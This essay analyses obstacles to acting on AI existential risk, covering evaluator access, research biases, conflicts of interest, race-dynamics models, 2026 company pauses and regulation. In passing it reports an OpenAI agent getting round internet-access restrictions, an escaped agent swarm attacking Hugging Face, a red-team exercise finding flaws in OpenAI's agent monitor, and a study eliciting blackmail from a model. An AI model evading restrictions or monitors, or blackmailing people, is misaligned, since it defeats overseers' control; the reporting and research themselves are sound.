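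OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's approval. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for such arrangements yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

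Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe the two men have a reason to keep quiet.

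The promises have so far produced more access than results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Between those dates, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. No reports have yet appeared under OpenAI's November agreements. thezvi notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

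### The biases in the evidence

Even without secrecy, researchers would have to choose what to study. Casper and colleagues list six biases in the evidence about AI, including selective disclosure, which Microsoft practised with Bing Chat.

Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. They can train a model not to insult a group of people and check whether the training worked, but models trained this way still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. They also have more evidence about harms that have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions, which made it easier to neglect warnings before the tenth.

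Other biases come from who the researchers are. Research on AI fairness has focused on race and gender as Western societies understand them, so it may miss the effects of India's caste system, religious conflicts and 22 official languages. AI researchers also value performance highly. An analysis of 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019 found that the papers' stated values concerned how well systems worked far more than users' rights or ethical principles.

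The sixth bias is industry's involvement in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues also examined an article in which seventeen authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching AI policies. Five of them had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies.

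Two of these biases concern harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Such harms would be difficult to study even if every researcher were honest and independent, so these biases are technical obstacles by the definitions used here. They probably matter most for existential risk, because an AI-caused extinction would be unprecedented and can't be measured in a laboratory. A government that relied only on existing evidence would therefore tend to neglect this risk, though we can't infer from the lack of evidence what the missing evidence would show.

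Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI to the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which exaggerated scientific doubts to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but the request may still be reasonable, because the evidence is sometimes weak.

### What companies tell regulators

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies, which may know the most about AI, also give regulators the most evidence. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. After removing short attachments, duplicates and unsuitable files, they had 2,664 comments left and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

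A firm's comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows the number of sources other commenters cited in comments of the same length, as a multiple of the number firms cited. The differences in brackets could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | (1.6) | (1.2) | (1.5) |
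| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | (2.8) | (1.6) |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | (1.1) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Firms cited less of every type of evidence than the other organisations did, although six of the sixteen differences are uncertain. However, trade associations, which usually represent firms, cited two to three times as many government and legal sources as firms did. Firms could leave the careful documentation to their association and cite little in their own comments.

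Tran and colleagues also expected firms to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 firms.

These results give little support to the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information. Companies may still have influence, since they can also lobby politicians, testify to Congress and speak to the press. Counting citations also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence, and a company's most important evidence might be an internal test that it neither cites nor publishes. The comments concerned AI regulation in general, so the study provides little evidence of what companies tell governments about existential risk.

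### Interests on the concerned side

People who warn about AI have interests too. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report, funded FRI's adversarial collaboration and recommended many of the collaboration's concerned participants. A researcher who hopes for a grant from Open Philanthropy might hesitate to conclude that the risk is negligible. Someone who has spent ten years working on AI risk would also lose standing, and perhaps a job, if everyone agreed that the risk was tiny. Even honest researchers with these interests could judge counterarguments too harshly.

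It is unclear how much this affects people's estimates. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report and published Thorstad's extremely low estimate, which suggests that it did not only want to hear about danger. Some people have also given up something to issue warnings. Hinton left his job at Google and said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect the company.

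Researchers may also design experiments to alarm people. Aengus Lynch, lead author on Anthropic's blackmail study, told Transformer that he wanted to "purposely create a demo which is as shockingly harmful as possible" (*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). Most news coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail.

Evaluators have reasons to worry about offending AI companies. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies provide access and free use of their models. Even so, in May 2026 METR published its opinion that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. That is encouraging, but it can't show how often evaluators soften their criticism.

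Commercial ties may be a bigger problem. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty. Faculty belongs to the consulting company Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture may be too large to depend on this money, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they do other significant business.

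AI companies may profit from claims that their products are dangerously powerful. In *AI Going Rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that companies promote the idea of artificial general intelligence to raise their value, and that a developer who warns about losing control of AI is sure to get attention. Companies do have this incentive, but such warnings also invite regulation and frighten customers. A company might benefit most from persuading people that AI in general is dangerous but that it manages its own AI safely.

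### How much a biased source should count

A source's interests affect how strongly its statements count as evidence, but not whether they are true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If the model were safe, its developer and an independent reviewer would each call it safe 99% of the time. If it were dangerous, the developer would still call it safe 90% of the time, and the reviewer 30% of the time.

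| Statement | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any statement | 20% |
| The developer calls it safe | 18.5% |
| The reviewer calls it safe | 7% |
| The developer calls it dangerous | 71% |

The developer's reassurance hardly changes the estimate, and it would be a mistake to become more worried just because a company with a stake in the answer denied the risk. The admission in the last row is strong evidence because the developer would almost never make it about a safe model. It would be weaker evidence if warnings attracted investors. If a developer called 10% of safe models and 10% of dangerous models dangerous, a warning would not be evidence either way, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

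A source's motives matter much less when people can check its claim directly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so a reader might suspect that the article leaves out facts in OpenAI's favour. But its claim that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to comes from Apollo's own announcement, where readers can check it.

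### Ethics and safety researchers

Interests explain some of the distrust in debates about AI, but researchers also belong to different communities. AI safety researchers study how to keep increasingly capable systems under control, and some are mainly concerned with existential risk. AI ethics researchers tend to study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of co-author ties were within one community. The figure would have been around half if people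 had chosen co-authors without regard to community.

The separation is probably real, but it may be weaker than the 83.1% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and people who write a paper together share its keywords. Co-authors would therefore often get the same label even if they had no preference for their own community. Just over half of these authors had matched keywords from both fields, so many researchers don't belong neatly to either side.

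Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

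None of this shows group loyalty directly. People with different training who attend different conferences will rarely write papers together, even if they respect each other. The "safety" keywords also covered much more than existential risk. Still, researchers who rarely work with the other side have fewer chances to learn why its members disagree. FRI's participants also gave considerable weight to the views of people like themselves.

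### The distraction argument

Many people on the ethics side object that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
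2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that it does distract from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt every part of the first premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth of investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the risks of their products. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputations are at stake, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about current problems such as deepfakes.

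Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum. Concern about extinction can lead people to take other risks from AI more seriously, and an analysis from 2023 found that web searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations in the field, had held steady or grown. They accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend money on cleaning their training data, which might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

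The paper makes a good case that there is little evidence that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms, but a less convincing case that they cause little distraction. All kinds of interest in AI grew after ChatGPT, so attention to present harms could have increased and still be lower than it would have been without the warnings. A few examples of what politicians did can't rule this out. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but readers can check the paper's examples and reasoning themselves.

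The argument that discussing extinction risk is a distraction can't show that the risk is small, because whether the attention is misplaced depends partly on how large the risk is. If the chance of extinction were 50%, few people would call discussion of it a distraction.

### What the academic literature leaves out

Critics from outside the safety community also object to how researchers study existential risk. Bareis and colleagues, all affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject they had found in two large academic databases in September 2024. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

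Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined artificial general intelligence poorly. Some assumed, without explaining how, that machines would become conscious, and many gave probabilities or dates that Bareis and colleagues think nobody can calculate. Almost none discussed the social and material conditions that advanced AI would depend on, such as investment, chips, data centres and international politics. Thorstad was an exception, arguing that physical and economic limits would slow the growth of machine intelligence.

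The omission matters because these conditions affect when dangerous systems could exist and who would control them. A paper that treats AI as a single agent improving by itself can't examine whether a shortage of chips would give people more time, or whether competing companies would waste that time.

The review probably makes the literature look worse than it is, because it leaves out preprints, books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place. Carlsmith's report and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, consider some of the social or material conditions that the 81 papers mostly ignore. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers expecting them to be more rigorous, but on this subject the more detailed work may often be elsewhere.

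In their review, Bareis and colleagues also make at least one doubtful claim about politics. They credit Andreessen with helping to move the existential risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking, but he rejects arguments for existential risk. As scholars who study technology's place in society, they have a professional interest in concluding that the field needs more social analysis. Their central finding doesn't depend on their motives, however, because readers can check the 81 papers for the missing discussion.

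## Why accepting the risk does not lead to action

The heads of the leading AI companies have not stopped building AI, although we would normally expect people who think a technology could kill everyone to stop building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Less than three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI is also in the race, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

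Amodei argues that a careful company can lower the risk by taking part in AI development. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He calls this a race to the top. Suppose the risk would be 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it. Staying in would then be right even for someone who finds 18% appalling. But thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. If this effect outweighs the safety benefits, the risk with Anthropic might be 22%. Nobody can observe a world without the company to find out which is true, and its employees would obviously prefer the answer to be 18%.

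### Who gains and who pays

Even a company that judges the risk correctly may accept too much of it, because it takes much of the gain and other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a company would earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model now and not next year, and its customers would gain another $150 billion. A catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion. An early release pays for the company if the extra chance of catastrophe is below

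$50 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 5%

and for the world only if it is below

$200 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.2%

Anywhere between those figures, the company gains by doing something that leaves the world worse off. Lawsuits usually narrow such gaps. For example, an oil company that expects to pay for a spill has a reason to prevent it. But no court can collect $100 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion, and no courts would exist after human extinction. The directors have a reason to avoid extinction because they would die too, but their own deaths are a tiny part of the harm.

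Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly. A long wait may also hurt a company much less when its rivals have to wait too.

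### Two games

In a simple model, two equally able laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Winning the market alone is worth 10 to a laboratory. If both slow down, they share the market safely, which is worth 6 to each because neither has to pay for a race. Losing the market or suffering a disaster is worth 0. A laboratory that races against a slow rival wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a 10% chance of disaster. The table gives the average result for A, then for B.

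| 10% chance of disaster | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| A races | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so they both race and get 4.5, although they could have had 6. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. They need someone to punish racing with a penalty of more than 4.5.

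Now raise the chance of disaster to 50% and leave everything else alone.

| 50% chance of disaster | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is an assurance game. A still does better by racing if B races, but if B slows down, A does better by slowing down too. No penalty is needed to make A slow down, but A has to be at least 71% sure that B will, so a vague expression of goodwill probably won't be enough.

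With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of disaster exceeds 40%. The threshold is high because a disaster in this example is no worse than losing the market. If a disaster has a payoff of −90, the threshold falls to 4%. Two laboratories with the same technology could therefore be playing different games because one is more worried about disaster than the other.

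Companies' public support for regulation is weak evidence of whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, since in both games they would like a rule that binds everyone. Better evidence would be how a company acts when it can verify that its rivals have slowed down. It would speed up in a prisoner's dilemma and slow down too in an assurance game. Some statements suggest an assurance game. Michaël Trazzi reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed that he would pause if everyone else did. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes how hard it is to make safety decisions without knowing what standards rivals apply. But companies can make such statements without committing to anything. Amodei's position on a complete stop fits neither game, because he thinks stopping would be undesirable even if it were feasible.

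A third possibility is that laboratories race even though racing is against their own interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Suppose a disaster counts as −90 and each laboratory that races adds an independent 10% risk. If laboratory B races, laboratory A can expect −9 by slowing down and about −13 by racing as well. Racing would then be a mistake even for a selfish laboratory with a reckless rival, and "if we don't, they will" would be a bad reason to race.

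### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which teams choose how much safety to give up, not just whether to race. It works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
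4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

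s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would choose complete safety, while five teams would choose s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. The table uses the same values of μ and e, with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the other cases.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
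|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, and so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level, s, is only its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, s is 0.2 and the team has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

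Neither result holds everywhere. Knowing more about rivals can lower the risk: with e = 0.5, μ = 1 and two teams, the chance of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also make the race safer when capability matters much more than precautions. At μ = 10 and e = 1, if teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

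The result about knowledge is compatible with the assurance game, in which laboratories need to see what their rivals are doing, because the two involve different information. A laboratory benefits from knowing that its rivals are being careful, but knowing that they are close behind may do harm. An outside evaluator could in principle publish how careful each laboratory is without revealing how close the race is.

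The model's biggest simplification is to assume that the first AI ends the race. Companies have overtaken one another many times since 2023, and a company that loses one round can recover. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates, which nobody in the industry knows. A commenter in the discussion *AI arms race* points out that developers may need some safety for a system to work in the real world at all. The model also leaves out governments and gives every team the same enmity towards every other. These simplifications make the percentages useless as estimates, but the model does show how teams that all dislike disaster can still choose a high risk of one.

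### Could a few leaders just agree?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI all warn of the danger while building AI, and they are rich, clever and well connected. Grace suggests that if they decided together that they wanted to pause, they might be able to get the other necessary people to cooperate and work out how to police the pause. Those people include the leader of China, and she wonders whether anyone has tried calling him.

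Commenters on a copy of the post, *An easy coordination problem*, gave several answers. One was that most of these men have borrowed power, which they might lose if they stopped making progress. Another was that chief executives have less control over their companies than they want people to think. Some commenters doubted that the warnings were sincere. One suggested that two companies might each prefer a 49% chance of taking over the world, with a 2% chance of destroying it, to a guaranteed half. That gamble gives each company a slightly smaller share on average, so it would appeal only to a company that valued complete control more than twice as highly as half.

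The point about borrowed power is probably the strongest of these. A chief executive who announced an indefinite pause a month after a record share sale might soon be replaced by someone with other views. The objection is weaker against a joint pause, because investors couldn't move their money to a rival that hadn't paused.

Grace's question about China now has a partial answer. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, so they had access to each other. After the September meeting, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In the two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but set no limits. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay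 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release. Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and the meeting came days after the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules. This partly supports Grace. The leaders can evidently talk and reach small agreements, but at least one of them doesn't want a large one.

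### The record of 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A laboratory that expected its rivals to keep racing would make this change in either of the two games.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's argument that society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories wanted the ability to slow development, which is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown.

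Some companies slowed down anyway. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. In September OpenAI paused again, after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access.

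On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. No incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are to follow, although smaller-scale research continues. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

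These pauses are evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma model, in which no company ever slows down alone. But a short pause may be in a company's own interest. Another escaped swarm or stolen model would be expensive, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. The companies also kept releasing models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, though it has since put further general releases on hold. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article that mocks the slowdown. Google may have planned those releases long before, so they don't show that it was exploiting its rivals' caution, but it clearly wasn't copying that caution.

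Governments have produced one voluntary agreement and a few binding laws. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already place legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

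| Measure | Who is bound | To what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | No pretraining of its next model before January; a gap before new models help to build later ones | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody; it has no legal force |
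| US–China agreement | The two governments | Talks, and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can impose fines |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents | State authorities, through civil penalties |

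The binding measures mostly concern how companies manage and report risks, and none limits how fast a company may make its models more capable. Only the measure in the first row slows any company down, and Anthropic can end that delay at any time.

### Slow laws and limits that are hard to check

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes US federal legislation as largely stalled. This may change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Trump could still veto what they pass. The proposals also differ widely. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside tests with government power to block dangerous models, evaluators inside companies, the waiting period, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports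 that some safety experts consider this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

Even a popular law takes time to pass and enforce. If METR is right that the length of task AI systems can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a law that took two years from first draft to enforcement would see nearly seven doublings, and systems could then finish tasks about a hundred times as long as when it was drafted. Lawfare criticises many state and federal bills for treating AI as a static technology, so that their definitions may not cover later models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027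 and August 2028.

An international limit would also need inspectors. They could probably find the largest data centres, which use tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of agents that do AI research. Amodei's waiting period would restrict only some of that research, and a breach might be undetectable from outside the building.

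Limits on computing power also go out of date. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. If a treaty set the limit low enough to cover a training run on 100,000 chips, two years later an equally capable system could be trained on 25,000 and fall below it. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, bringing more and more data centres under it.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison works reasonably well within one country but is much more doubtful between rival countries, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a laboratory is obeying the limit might also see enough to help a laboratory at home catch up.

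### The case against restraint

Many people think restraint would be a mistake, partly because they worry about who would hold power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules that only rich companies can afford to follow to protect those companies from competition. Le Pogam has an interest here because he runs a smaller AI company, but that doesn't refute his objections. In the race model, fewer teams usually means less danger, but it also means more power for each team. OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence but also argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Exempting small companies from the rules would help, but only until one of them reached the frontier.

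Others fear that the less scrupulous side would win. Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country but a weaker reason never to slow down, because a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. The objection also assumes that the leader could control what it built, and Grace's example of the horses bears on that assumption.

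Restraint can also come too early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act in the world well enough to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause that achieves little might make people less willing to accept one later, when it would help.

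The most important objection to slowing AI development may be that people would die waiting for its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of the 8 billion people alive. If we count only people alive today, a one-year delay would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by more than 2.5 points. The decade of slower development that Kokotajlo proposes in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) should lead to fewer deaths than a halt, since progress would continue and doctors could keep using existing models.

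FRI's median skeptic put the total risk by 2100 at 0.12%, so on these figures even a one-year delay that removed all of it would cause more deaths than it prevented. At the median concerned participant's estimate of 20%, the delay would break even if it removed just an eightieth of the risk. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could accept a much longer delay at either estimate. The delay would also cause fewer deaths in the view of anyone who expects clinical trials to hold up the cures anyway.

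## How the two kinds of obstacle reinforce each other

Technical obstacles make it harder to act on AI risk. A year's delay in AI development could save lives or lead to more deaths, depending on how large the risk is. Nobody can measure the risk, so supporters and opponents of delay can reasonably reject each other's policies, and companies keep developing AI in the meantime. Non-technical obstacles in turn make the risk harder to estimate, because hurry and secrecy limit what researchers can find out, and any estimate depends partly on how well people will respond to the risk.

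### Acting before the evidence arrives

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the central problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report traces the dilemma to both a technical obstacle, gaps in scientific understanding, and a non-technical one, companies' private knowledge of their own systems. It adds that market failures and slow institutions make the dilemma worse, and would cause problems even if the evidence were available.

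How long is it worth waiting? Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, in which case it will do $100 billion of damage. A precaution costs $5 billion and prevents all the damage if it is in place in time. A government that acts now pays $5 billion. One that waits for conclusive evidence pays only if the danger is real, but there is a chance q that the evidence will come too late. The average cost of waiting is

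10% × (q × $100 billion + (1 − q) × $5 billion)

which is less than $5 billion as long as q is below 47%.

Slow institutions increase q. If conclusive evidence would appear 18 months before the damage, a government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law would act too late if it waited for that evidence, while one that needs a year would have enough time. Slower governments should therefore be willing to act on weaker evidence.

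The objection to acting early is that a slow government will also be slow to correct its mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for acting early by pointing to the history of the internet. The internet's designers chose security conventions for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained long afterwards because so much depended on the original design. But a badly designed early law could last just as long. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties and revising the rules as evidence accumulates. This advice is sensible, but it works best for governments that can revise their rules quickly, and they face the least severe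 dilemma.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is weak, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law forbids the release of any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and well-informed estimates for a new model run from 0.1% to 20%. With these estimates, neither the government nor the company can prove whether the risk is above or below 1%. The company can therefore release the model if the government has to prove that the risk is above 1%, but not if the company has to prove that it is below.

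A party that doesn't bear the burden of proof benefits from doubt, so it has a reason to preserve it. Bommasani and colleagues quote a tobacco executive who wrote "Doubt is our product". In 1954, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty about smoking, while research they funded privately supported the link to disease. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, but whatever its motives, a company benefits from a rule that lets it proceed while the risk is uncertain.

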